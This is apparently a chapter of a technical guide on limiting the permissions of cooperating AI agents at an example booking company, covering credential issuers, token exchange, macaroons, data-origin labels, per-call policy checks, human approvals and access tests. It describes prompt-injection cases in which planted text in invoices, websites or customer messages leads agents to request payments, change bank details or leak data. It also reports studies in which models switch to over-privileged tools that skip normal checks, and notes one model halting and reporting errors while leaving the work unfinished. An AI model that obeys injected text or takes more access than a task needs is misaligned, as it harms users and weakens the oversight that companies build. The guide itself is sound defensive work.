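Strict delegation systems have this difficulty by design. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) requires that no skill, a packaged ability that can call other skills, grant a capability it lacks. Authority therefore cannot grow as work moves down a chain, so the agent at the top needs every permission that the agents below it will use. At the booking company, the planning agent would need all 13 operations in the table, including deploying builds and erasing the staging database. It is a poor choice for so much access because it reads text from strangers. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) suggests that a planner may need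 no tools.

### A separate issuer for each role's access

The company can avoid this by separating the right to request work from the right to do it. A program called an issuer holds the table of grants and gives each agent access for its own role:

1. The planning agent asks the issuer for a kind of task, such as adding a table.
2. The issuer checks that the planning agent may request this kind of task from the migration agent.
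3. It gives the migration agent a credential for the grants that are in that agent's role and that the task needs.
4. The credential expires when the task ends.

| Design | Operations the planning agent holds | Operations the migration agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The planning agent delegates from its one grant | 1 | 1, which is too few |
| The planning agent holds everything it delegates | 13 | 5 |
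| A separate issuer grants access by role | 1 | 5 |

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built an issuer that gives out a signed token for each approved tool call. In one example policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. Agents can still message one another, but a message gives the receiver no new access.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes separate rules for which permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent can be good at a job without being able to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy.

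### The confused-deputy risk

An issuer limits what a hijacked planning agent can do directly, but the agent can still request work that it couldn't do itself. For example, the planning agent can't change a database, but a prompt injection in an issue could lead it to request a change, which the migration agent would make with a valid credential.

Surapani and colleagues give an invoice example of this failure. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The payment service accepts the finance agent's valid credential and pays.

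The issuer therefore needs to know who started the task. If $R$ is the set of grants in the receiver's role and $O$ is the set of operations that the company allows for tasks from that origin, the receiver gets

$$A = R \cap N \cap O$$

The booking company might use these limits for migrations:

| Who started the task | What the planning agent may request |
|---|---|
| A hotel manager, through a public issue | A new table or an empty column |
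| An employee | The same, plus changes to existing columns |
| A database administrator | The same, plus deletions |

An ordinary program has to record the origin when the task begins. Otherwise a hijacked planning agent could claim that an administrator had asked.

The stricter rule in *Conflux* would block the waiting list altogether, because the hotel manager who influenced the change has no database permissions. The table above lets the company decide in advance what it is willing to do at a customer's suggestion.

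The issuer must also apply some limits to the whole task. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that two agents allowed one purchase each will make two purchases. If the planning agent splits a translation job with a $5 budget between two runs, both must draw on the same $5. The issuer should reserve money before a run spends it, and process one reservation at a time so that the two runs can't both claim the last dollar.

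### Token exchange

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service, has an extension for passing work along a chain. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade the token it received for a new one that works at the next service. In the paper's example, the new token lasts one minute.

At the booking company, a short chain could go like this:

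1. A developer asks for the waiting list, and the planning agent gets a token that identifies the developer and lets the agent request tasks.
2. The planning agent sends the token to the migration agent along with the task.
3. The migration agent presents the token to the issuer, proves its own identity and asks for access to the staging database.
4. The issuer returns a new token that works only there.

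The new token would include these details:

```json
{
  "sub": "developer@booking.example",
  "aud": "staging-database",
  "scope": "create_table",
  "act": {
    "sub": "migration-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the person the agents are working for. The `aud` field names the token's intended recipient, and the `act` fields list the agents, starting with the current one. This is useful for logging, but under the standard, earlier agents in the chain are "informational only", and services must ignore them when deciding on access. If the company wants to restrict what the planning agent can pass on, the issuer has to apply the restriction before issuing the token.

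The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, either. That lets the migration agent get access that the planning agent never had, but a careless policy could widen access at every step. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the issuer doesn't check who is asking, a thief could use one stolen token to get others. Canceling the first token doesn't automatically cancel the second, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

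The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the developer. The company should avoid this because the logs would then omit the agents, as they do when an agent uses a person's login.

Two drafts would add firmer rules. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe agents that act for people. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors. Wei and Xiong note that in A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another, a signed "agent card" establishes who an agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that another agent passes to it.

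### Credentials that a holder can only narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the issuer each time it wants a narrower token. A macaroon, a kind of credential that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed for cloud services, lets the holder narrow it alone. Suppose the build system gives the coding agent a macaroon for reading all test results:

1. The coding agent wants a helper agent to investigate one failed test. It adds the condition "only the waiting-list branch" and passes on the narrower macaroon.
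2. The helper adds "only before 3:00 p.m." and passes the result to a second helper.
3. The second helper can read one branch's test results until 3:00.

The protection comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can calculate without the key. The build system has a secret key $K$ and starts with a random number $n$. With the two conditions $c_1$ and $c_2$, the codes are

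$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, n), \quad s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, c_1), \quad s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

Each macaroon contains its conditions but only the latest code. The build system can repeat the calculation from $K$ and compare the result with that code. To remove the 3:00 limit, the second helper would need $s_1$, which it can't work out from $s_2$.

Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it within its conditions, and the build system has to be able to check every condition that an agent might add. An agent can also only narrow access that it already has, so macaroons suit a coding agent that splits up its own work but don't solve the problem of a planning agent that requests work it can't do itself.

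### Harmless grants that combine

Agents with narrow credentials can still combine what they can do. Suppose the company adds a support agent that can read customer records but can't publish anything. It also lets the content agent, which can't read those records, post public service notices without review. Each agent's access is reasonable on its own, but if the support agent sends the content agent a description of a fault that includes a guest's name, the content agent may post it. An attacker could cause this deliberately with a prompt injection in a customer's message.

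The company could prohibit the combination. In Muruaga's system, a program records the kinds of action agents have taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination, such as reading private data and then sending a message outside the company. On InjecAgent, a collection of simulated attacks, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded when the list of prohibited pairs was complete, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair.

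Muruaga also tested the protection on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model were fully hijacked. The protection reduced the success rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the kind of work. But in separate runs, it also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and 13.9 points without it.

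A list of prohibited pairs of actions can miss longer routes, such as reading data, saving it in a file and then sending the file to a colleague. The system can also prohibit longer sequences, but its record covers only one session, so it won't stop an attacker who reads the data in one session and sends it in another.

Such a ban would be too broad for the booking company. Once the support agent had read any customer record, the content agent couldn't post any notice in the same session, even one about planned maintenance.

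### Labels for the origin of data

Labels on data allow finer decisions. Each label records where a piece of data came from and who may see it, and data combined from several sources gets the restrictions of all of them. A program can then refuse to publish a notice based on customer records but allow one based on the maintenance schedule.

The program can't tell which source a model relied on for a particular sentence, so it has to give everything an agent writes the restrictions of everything the agent has read in that run. After the support agent opens one customer record, all its messages for the rest of that run count as private. The company can start a new run for unrelated work so that the restrictions don't spread to it.

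Restrictions can also disappear between systems. In an example by Wei and Xiong, a policy that allows sending one summary to Alice is turned into a credential for sending mail, and a later system checks only that the credential is valid. No system enforces the original limit to one summary and one recipient. A label stating the restriction has to stay attached to the data, and the last program before publication has to check it.

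Labels can protect an agent's inputs too. AgentCap refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, but allows it if the user's own request also identifies the recipient. With GPT-5.4, AgentCap blocked every attack in the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks, but this result comes from a single run and doesn't show how much this origin check contributed.

Labels don't cover everything that agents can infer. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent with access to records, tickets, messages and code changes may infer something commercially sensitive that none of them contains. That conclusion won't have a strict label if none of its sources has one.

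### Fixed messages instead of free text

The company can also make it harder for outside text to reach agents with powerful access. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a design in which one model reads untrusted text and passes only structured data to the model that makes the plan. At the booking company, a reader agent with no other access could fill in a form with the type of request, the part of the product and the issue number. The planning agent would see the form but not the text of the issue.

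The planning agent's request to the migration agent can be a form too:

```json
{
  "task": "add_table",
  "table": "waiting_list",
  "columns": {
    "hotel_id": "integer",
    "arrival": "date",
    "party_size": "integer"
  },
  "origin": "public issue 2041"
}
```

An ordinary program checks each field and fills in the origin itself. The form shouldn't have a field for notes, because a prompt injection would fit there. Even a table name can hold a short instruction, so the program should also limit the length of names and the words they may contain.

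The migration agent also reads the repository, where the coding agent's comments are free text. The company should let the migration agent read only the main branch, where a person has approved every change.

Forms don't work for every agent. The coding agent needs a fuller description of the waiting list than a few fields can hold. It can receive free text because it can change only its own branches and a person has to approve the merge. The ban on free text matters most for agents whose actions take effect without a person's approval.

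A fixed plan helps in a similar way. If the planning agent decides on all the steps before any agent reads outside text, that text can't add another step. Del Rosario and colleagues caution that the text can still corrupt the data within a step, for example by ending up in an email that the plan already included. A correct form can also contain a bad request, for example if a hijacked planning agent asks for a useless table.

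### Whether a review agent is a second lock

A review agent, which resembles the second key in Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock, might catch such mistakes. It adds less protection if it misses the same things as the first check.

Suppose the coding agent checks its own work and misses 10% of bad changes, and the review agent also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad changes get past both. In general, the share is

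$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

The last term is the review agent's miss rate on the changes that the coding agent has already missed, which are likely to be the harder ones. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Review agent's miss rate on those changes | Bad changes that pass both checks | Out of 500 bad changes |
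|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 5 |
| 50% | 5% | 25 |
| 90% | 9% | 45 |
| 100% | 10% | 50 |

Two agents that share a model and inputs may be close to the bottom of this table. The review agent might catch a careless slip, but it probably won't catch an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge or resist a prompt injection that has already fooled the coding agent.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an automated checker use a different prompt, persona or model. A different model should help more than a different persona, because the same model has the same gaps in knowledge whatever its persona. The review agent could also work from the approved form instead of the coding agent's explanation, and use tests that the coding agent can't edit. Ordinary code is even better for detecting changed permissions, because it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection.

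The company can measure the overlap by giving both agents the same 200 bad changes. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the same changes. If both miss the same 15, the review agent adds little.

### What happened in teams of coding agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested several kinds of review and compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. For the software tasks, each team had one manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders, which couldn't message one another. The researchers tested five models and typically ran each team design about 30 times per model.

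In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The other task involved a news recommender that would attract fewer views if it avoided misinformation.

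The teams usually made less safe choices than a single agent. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Mythos Preview, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and between 12 and 17 points for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing its model alone, or even by testing the team on a different task.

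Review didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with both ordinary and safety-focused instructions. Every reviewer ran on the same model as the coder. The results are a reason for caution about same-model review, but the researchers didn't measure how often a coder and its reviewer missed the same fault.

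The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts, so they were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm or try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on the recommender, and the 16% result wasn't statistically significant.

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. Averaged across the models, both measures together raised the sepsis score by 32 points over an ordinary team. The lead alone raised it by 26 points and the specification alone by 15. On the recommender, both measures together added about nine points, while the lead alone added less than two.

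This remedy conflicts with least privilege, because the safety lead could change any file in the team's workspace. The booking company could instead let a lead test the whole application in staging and block a release, while leaving repairs to the coding agent. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement. In their closest variant, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, which could read files but not edit them. This didn't reliably work. The reports depended on a coder noticing the problem first, so the booking company's lead should run its own tests of the whole application before every release.

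## Checking each action while agents run

So far, the booking company has limited each agent's permissions by role, so they have to cover every task the agent might get. For example, the coding agent can write to every branch whose name begins with `agent/`, although its work on the waiting list requires only one.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe the same gap in a coding assistant that uses GitHub through MCP. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. With an older kind of GitHub token, it gets about 40 tools that work in every repository its user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. A narrower token would fit this task, but the next might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. With fixed permissions, a company has to either grant too much from the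 start or have a person approve each additional permission.

### What a policy check looks at

A policy check on every tool call can close much of this gap. Surapani and colleagues treat the call as the right moment to decide, because the program can then consider both whose authority the agent is using and where the text behind the request came from. The check has five inputs:

- **Agent:** the identity that makes the call, taken from its credential.
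- **Task:** the record that the issuer created when the work began.
- **Tool:** the operation that the agent wants to perform.
- **Arguments:** the details that the agent fills in, such as an article number or a recipient.
- **Data origin:** the sources that the agent has read during this run.

The check allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. A system based only on roles uses the first and third inputs. The agent supplies only the tool and the arguments, and the other three inputs come from records that it can't change.

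The credential broker is a good place for the check, because the agent can't reach the service without it.

### One refused call, from request to log entry

Suppose an employee asks for the guide to tourist taxes, and the research agent has already collected notes from public websites:

1. The issuer creates a task that lets the content agent edit one draft, article 442, until 5 p.m.
2. The content agent reads the notes. One website contained a prompt injection, which says that the booking company's bank details have changed.
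3. The agent asks to put a new account number in article 318, "Paying your invoice", a draft it wrote last week.
4. The broker identifies the agent and the task, and looks up what the agent has read during the run.
5. The agent and the tool pass the check, because the content agent may edit its own drafts. The arguments fail, because the task covers only article 442. The data origin fails too, because the company doesn't accept payment details from a run that has read outside websites.
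6. The broker refuses the call. It tells the agent that the task covers only article 442 and that it can report other problems to a person.
7. The broker adds an entry to the log:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T14:07:22Z",
  "agent": "content-agent",
  "run": 8841,
  "task": "tourist-tax-guide",
  "started_by": "employee@booking.example",
  "tool": "edit_draft",
  "arguments": { "article": 318, "text_digest": "9f2c41" },
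  "origins": ["task request", "public websites"],
  "decision": "refused",
  "failed_rules": ["article outside task", "payment details"],
  "policy_version": 57
}
```

WordPress's own permissions would have allowed this edit, since a Contributor may change its own drafts. The log contains a digest of the text instead of the text, which could include private data. It lists both rules that the edit broke so that the company can see whether one of them would have been enough to block it. The version number shows which rules applied that day.

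Like GitHub's output checks, this check can't evaluate content. If the website had planted a false tax rate for article 442, the broker would have allowed the edit.

The check also depends on the task record. Parkinson and colleagues note that an estimate of the access a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. If a model makes the estimate after reading outside text, a prompt injection in that text can influence the estimate. The booking company should therefore write a template for each common kind of task and have an ordinary program fill in details such as the article number.

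### Six designs for setting the limits

Researchers have proposed several ways to set such limits automatically.

| Design | What sets the limit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A policy on tool calls, which the system can narrow automatically but widens only with approval | At each call |
| MiniScope | A hierarchy of permissions, from which the system selects those for the task | For each task |
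| AgenTRIM | A filter on the tools the agent can see | At each step |
| PAuth | The specific operations that the user's request implies | When an operation reaches the service |
| Risk-aware gating | The risk of each tool, and whether a trusted step has authorized its use | At each step |
| Elastic least privilege | A price, a budget and a maximum set by the agent's owner | When the agent asks for more access |

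Progent's rule about widening access is worth copying. If the automatic part makes a mistake, the agent may fail at its task, but it doesn't gain access.

The designs also differ in whether the agent sees tools it may not use. AgenTRIM and risk-aware gating hide those tools, while a policy check evaluates a call after the agent has made it. Hiding a tool makes the agent less likely to call it, but the service still has to reject the call if the agent makes it by name.

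### A test of hiding risky tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe a design called risk-aware gating, which divides tools into three levels of risk. Low-risk tools only read or have no outside effect, and medium-risk tools make changes that are easy to reverse. High-risk tools take actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or transfer value.

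The system looks for the cheapest series of tools that completes the task. If each step costs 1, the cost of a series is

$$\text{number of steps} + \lambda \times \text{total risk}$$

The system scores each route by adding its number of steps to $\lambda$ times its total risk, then chooses the route with the lowest score. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. A higher $\lambda$ makes the system avoid risk more strongly. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one high-risk step or four low-risk ones. The four-step route scores 4 for any $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the one-step route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the system chooses it. With $\lambda = 2$, the one-step route scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system chooses the four-step route.

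The system shows the agent only the tools for the next step. It also withholds a medium- or high-risk tool until a trusted step has established a particular fact, such as the right recipient for an email.

Iyer and Babu tested the design on 182 simulated tasks with about 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool seemed useful before the agent was authorized to use it. The researchers tried three versions of a prompt injection on each of these 80 tasks, 240 attacks in all. Their first test agent was a simple program that followed every injection it could.

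| Tools the agent could see | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool usable at that step | 75% | 100% |
| Tools needed for the next step, whatever their risk | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0% | 89% |
| Risk-aware gating, $\lambda = 2$ | 0% | 100% |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the system sometimes chose the short route and then withheld the risky tool that route needed, so the agent got stuck. In tests with seven language models, gating reduced successful attacks from 25% to zero for every model, compared with showing the tools for the next step regardless of risk. The models still completed every task that required a risky action, but used about 17% more tokens on average.

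An agent can't call a tool that the system withholds, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. The system also rarely withheld a tool the agent needed, which is a more useful result. But the researchers designed the tasks and described every tool's inputs and effects themselves. A company would have to write such descriptions for its own tools, and a mistake in them could expose a dangerous tool or block a necessary one.

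Iyer and Babu say the design doesn't stop an agent from sending the wrong text to a recipient the system has confirmed, and that its protection fails if outside text can set the facts used to authorize actions. In the benchmark, the step that reads an email also establishes that the agent may delete it. The researchers assume that such approvals come from verified records or an explicit action by the user, and a company that copies the design has to make sure this is true.

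### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues have proposed elastic least privilege but haven't tested it. An agent starts with a small amount of access and can lease more, up to a maximum its owner has set. Leases draw on a budget that refills over time. When a lease expires, the agent goes back to its original access.

More powerful access costs more. In one suggested scale, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. The price also depends on what the agent has already done in the session. One rule prohibits combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If $\phi$ is the share of this combination that the session already has, the system multiplies the price by

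$$\frac{1}{1 - \phi}$$

At the booking company, the multiplier would be 1.5 after the planning agent read a public issue and 3 after it also read private code. If the agent then asked to post a public comment, the system would refuse outright. The restrictions last until the company discards the session's context, even if the agent gives up its access earlier. This rule would have blocked the leak in GitLost.

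A 2004 report had already proposed pricing access for people in the intelligence community. They had a reason to save their budgets, since running out could lead to an audit, but a model has no such reason unless somebody gives it one. The refusals and the budget cap would work on any model, but the prices help only if the model tries to limit its spending.

### Whether models choose the weaker tool

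*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models limit themselves to the access a task needs. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent six tools that can all complete the task, three with ordinary access and three with more access than necessary. In one scenario, the agent has to change who is listed as an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, which skips the usual checks.

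The ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a failed connection. The benchmark counts a violation if the agent uses a more powerful tool within five turns and before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool first in five scenarios, but it switched to a more powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

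The researchers then tried three remedies:

- **General safety training.** Training against harmful requests reduced one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a second model, the rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.
- **An instruction.** Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less so after errors.
- **Training on this specific choice.** This reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27%. The best of the three trained models still had a rate of about 19%. Scores on general tests fell by about 4% at most.

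General safety training probably failed to help because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Here the requests are harmless, and the model has to choose between permitted ways of carrying them out.

### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

A model may choose a powerful tool because nothing identifies it as powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added a label to each tool in ToolPrivBench showing the kind of access and a cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 9/10" (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, October 2026). They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under four conditions: with only the labels, with only an instruction to use the least privilege, with both, and with neither.

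On the benchmark, the labels reduced Qwen3.5-397B's violation rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels of the same form that gave only the tool's response time didn't reduce the rate for any model.

But the benchmark stops counting violations once an agent has tried every ordinary tool, even though each of these tools works on the second attempt. With labels, many agents tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one anyway. Kimi K2.5 had a violation rate of only 18% without labels or the instruction, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. It's more informative to look at how often agents completed the task without any powerful tool:

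| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction had a larger effect than the labels, probably because it told agents to retry a failed tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the work for someone else to do.

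In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both, it retried the first tool, which worked.

The labels can be useful even if some are wrong. In a smaller test on two models, most of the effect remained after the researchers replaced 30% of the labels with random numbers. But the labels need to come from a source that outsiders can't edit, since an attacker could otherwise mark a dangerous tool as harmless.

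Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so current agents may have quite different rates. But Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when no tool failed and in 70.4% when the ordinary tools failed on the first attempt, which suggests a simple fix. The booking company's broker can retry temporary errors itself, so that the agent sees far fewer of them. It can use request identifiers to make sure that no action happens twice.

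### Training or outside enforcement

Even the best-trained model in the ToolPrivBench study used excess privilege too often to be trusted with dangerous actions. A policy check blocks a prohibited call every time, however often the model attempts it. No task in ToolPrivBench requires the three powerful tools, so removing them would solve the whole problem in that benchmark.

Training and instructions are more useful where the rules leave a choice. The migration agent may need permission both to change one column and to rebuild a whole table. If a task permits both, the check will accept an unnecessary rebuild, but an agent trained or instructed to prefer narrow tools will avoid it. Such an agent also runs into fewer refusals and asks for fewer approvals.

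Many companies also can't train the model they rent. The booking company can still write an instruction, label its tools and enforce its own rules. It can do these in any order, but it should start with enforcement for anything that could cause serious harm. The instruction and labels are easy to add, though the company should test both on its own agents because some models completed fewer tasks with labeled tools.

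### Which actions need a person's approval

A rule can't settle every case, so the check holds some calls for a person. The booking company should require approval for four kinds of action:

| Kind of action | Example | Usually needs no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Deleting the old `guests` column | Adding an empty column |
| Public | Emailing all customers | Saving a draft |
| Costly | Ordering $2,000 worth of translations | Translating one page within the daily cap |
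| Widening access | Creating a token or changing a build workflow | Using a permission the task already includes |

The last kind is easy to overlook because creating a token does no harm by itself, but it can remove the limits on everything the agent does afterward.

When a tool falls between two levels of risk, Iyer and Babu assign the higher one, reasoning that this only adds another authorization step. That is sensible if a program can do the extra step, but if a person has to do it, every unnecessary request takes attention away from the important ones.

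Whether a call needs approval depends on its details as well as on the tool. An agent can email the five employees on the test list without approval, but it needs approval to send the same email to 400 customers. A series of small actions can also need approval if they add up to something that would need it as a single action.

### What the approver must see

An approver can't judge a request that says only "The content agent wants to use the email service." For the waiting-list announcement, the screen should show:

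| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Send one email immediately |
| Target | 400 customers, through the live account |
| Content | The full text, with every link listed separately |
| Origin | The employee who started the task, and the sources the agent read |
| Way back | None after sending |

An ordinary program should fill in this screen from the actual call, because a mistaken agent would describe its action wrongly and a hijacked one might describe it dishonestly. The agent can add an explanation, but the screen should label it as the agent's own.

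The approval should cover only that exact email and expire soon, perhaps within an hour. If the agent changes a word or adds a recipient, it needs a new approval. If nobody answers in time, the broker should refuse the call.

### When people see too many requests

In their proposal for elastic permissions, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A person who almost always approves has little reason to read the next request closely. The figure alone doesn't show that these users were careless, though, because most of the requests may have been fine.

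Having a person approve every call also takes time. If the booking company's six agents each make 200 tool calls a day and a person spends 20 seconds on each call, the approvals take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. If the check holds only ten of those 1,200 calls for approval, the person can spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes.

The company can reduce approval requests by replacing repeated ones with a rule. If people have approved the same harmless action 30 times, the task template can permit it. Agents can also group related requests into one review. Approving one migration script with five changes is easier than answering five separate prompts, and the approver can see how the changes fit together.

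A second model could block actions that the policy check allows, but it shouldn't make the final decision on an irreversible action, because a prompt injection could fool it too.

### The secrets in saved approvals

Many coding agents let users save an approval so they don't have to answer the same prompt again. In November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported that this option in Claude Code had exposed credentials in public repositories.

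Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, explains how approving a command can expose a password. A user asks Claude Code to look at a staging database, and it proposes a command that includes the password. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the whole command, including the password, in a settings file in the project's folder. The user may later upload that file to GitHub with the rest of the project.

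Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of this Claude Code settings file and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them, or about 1% of the files (IT Post, *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表*, 2026). It found another 1,160 secrets in older versions of repositories, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents (InfoQ, *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature*, 2026). In total, the 2,539 secrets were in 1,994 repositories and included database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials that give access to servers (Smith, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, 2026).

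Apiiro didn't try the credentials, so some may no longer work. The count also covers only public repositories. Private repositories may contain many more credentials, which other employees and agents can read.

The risk grows as people save more approvals. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files over 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, but fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes did. Apiiro saw the same behavior with recent Claude models, so the cause is how Claude Code saves approvals, not which model it runs. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code did this by default.

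TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) had already described the behavior in April. After Apiiro's report, the head of Claude Code said Anthropic was considering a way to remove secrets from saved approvals, according to IT Post.

Saving the exact command does have a security advantage, because the approval covers nothing else. If the user had approved every command for that database program, the agent could have deleted tables without asking. But anyone who finds the saved password can do whatever it allows, which may be far more than the one approved command.

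With a credential broker, a saved approval can be just as narrow without containing a password. The booking company should keep saved approvals in the broker's own records, where agents can't edit them, and give each one an end date. For example, an approval could let the migration agent read the staging database's structure until Friday.

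## Testing the limits, detecting a failure and cutting off access

The booking company has now limited every agent, but a setting can be wrong without anybody noticing. A branch rule may have a typo in its pattern, or a token may cover one repository too many. The company can find these mistakes by trying actions that should fail.

### An acceptance test for each agent

Each test uses the agent's own credential to try two actions, one that must succeed and one that something outside the agent must refuse.

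| Agent | Must succeed | Must fail | What should refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Read a public issue | Read a file in the security reports | The code host, because of the token's scope |
| Coding | Push a commit to `agent/test` | Push the same commit to the main branch | The branch rule |
| Review | Read a pull request | Push a commit to that pull request's branch | The code host, because of the token's scope |
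| Migration | Create an empty table in staging | Create the same table in production | PostgreSQL |
| Deployment | Release the approved build that is already running | Release an unapproved copy with one changed comment | The release program |
| Content | Save a draft | Publish that draft | WordPress |

The two actions in each row are as similar as possible, so if their outcomes differ, the limit is the most likely reason. The forbidden actions would do little harm if they succeeded.

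An ordinary program, not the language model, should send these requests. A model might decline to publish the draft, and the test would then pass even if WordPress would have allowed the request.

A forbidden action can also fail because the tool for it is missing. Suppose the content agent's connector has no publishing tool. The draft stays unpublished and the test seems to pass, but the agent's account may still have the Editor role. If the connector's next version adds a publishing tool, the agent will be able to publish. The error message usually reveals the difference:

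| Response to the forbidden request | Does the test pass? |
|---|---|
| "Unknown tool" | No, because the request never reached the service |
| "Connection timed out" | No, unless the test is of the firewall |
| "Token expired" | No, because a fresh token might work |
| "Permission denied", with a matching entry in the service's log | Yes |
| "Not found" | Unclear, because GitHub also gives this answer for private repositories that a token can't read |

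When it's unclear whether the agent's role blocked a forbidden request, the tester repeats the request as a control, using the same route and a credential that should be allowed to make it. If an Editor's account can publish the draft and the content agent's account can't, the role is responsible. If neither can, the test hasn't shown anything about the role.

Six pairs of actions are a minimum. The company's table has 144 combinations of agent, resource and operation, of which 19 should work and 125 should fail. A program could try all of them every night on test objects, such as an empty database table. It should also run after any change to a role, token or connector.

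These tests cover only direct access. To test an indirect route such as an automatic merge, the company can have the coding agent open a harmless pull request that passes every automatic check, and confirm that the change doesn't reach the main branch until a person approves it.

### Records that agents can't edit

A test shows that a limit worked at one moment. To find out what happened the rest of the time, the company needs a record of every tool call with six parts:

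| Part | Example | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Coding agent, run 9120 | Shows what to stop |
| Task | Waiting list, started by a developer | Shows whether the request fit the assignment |
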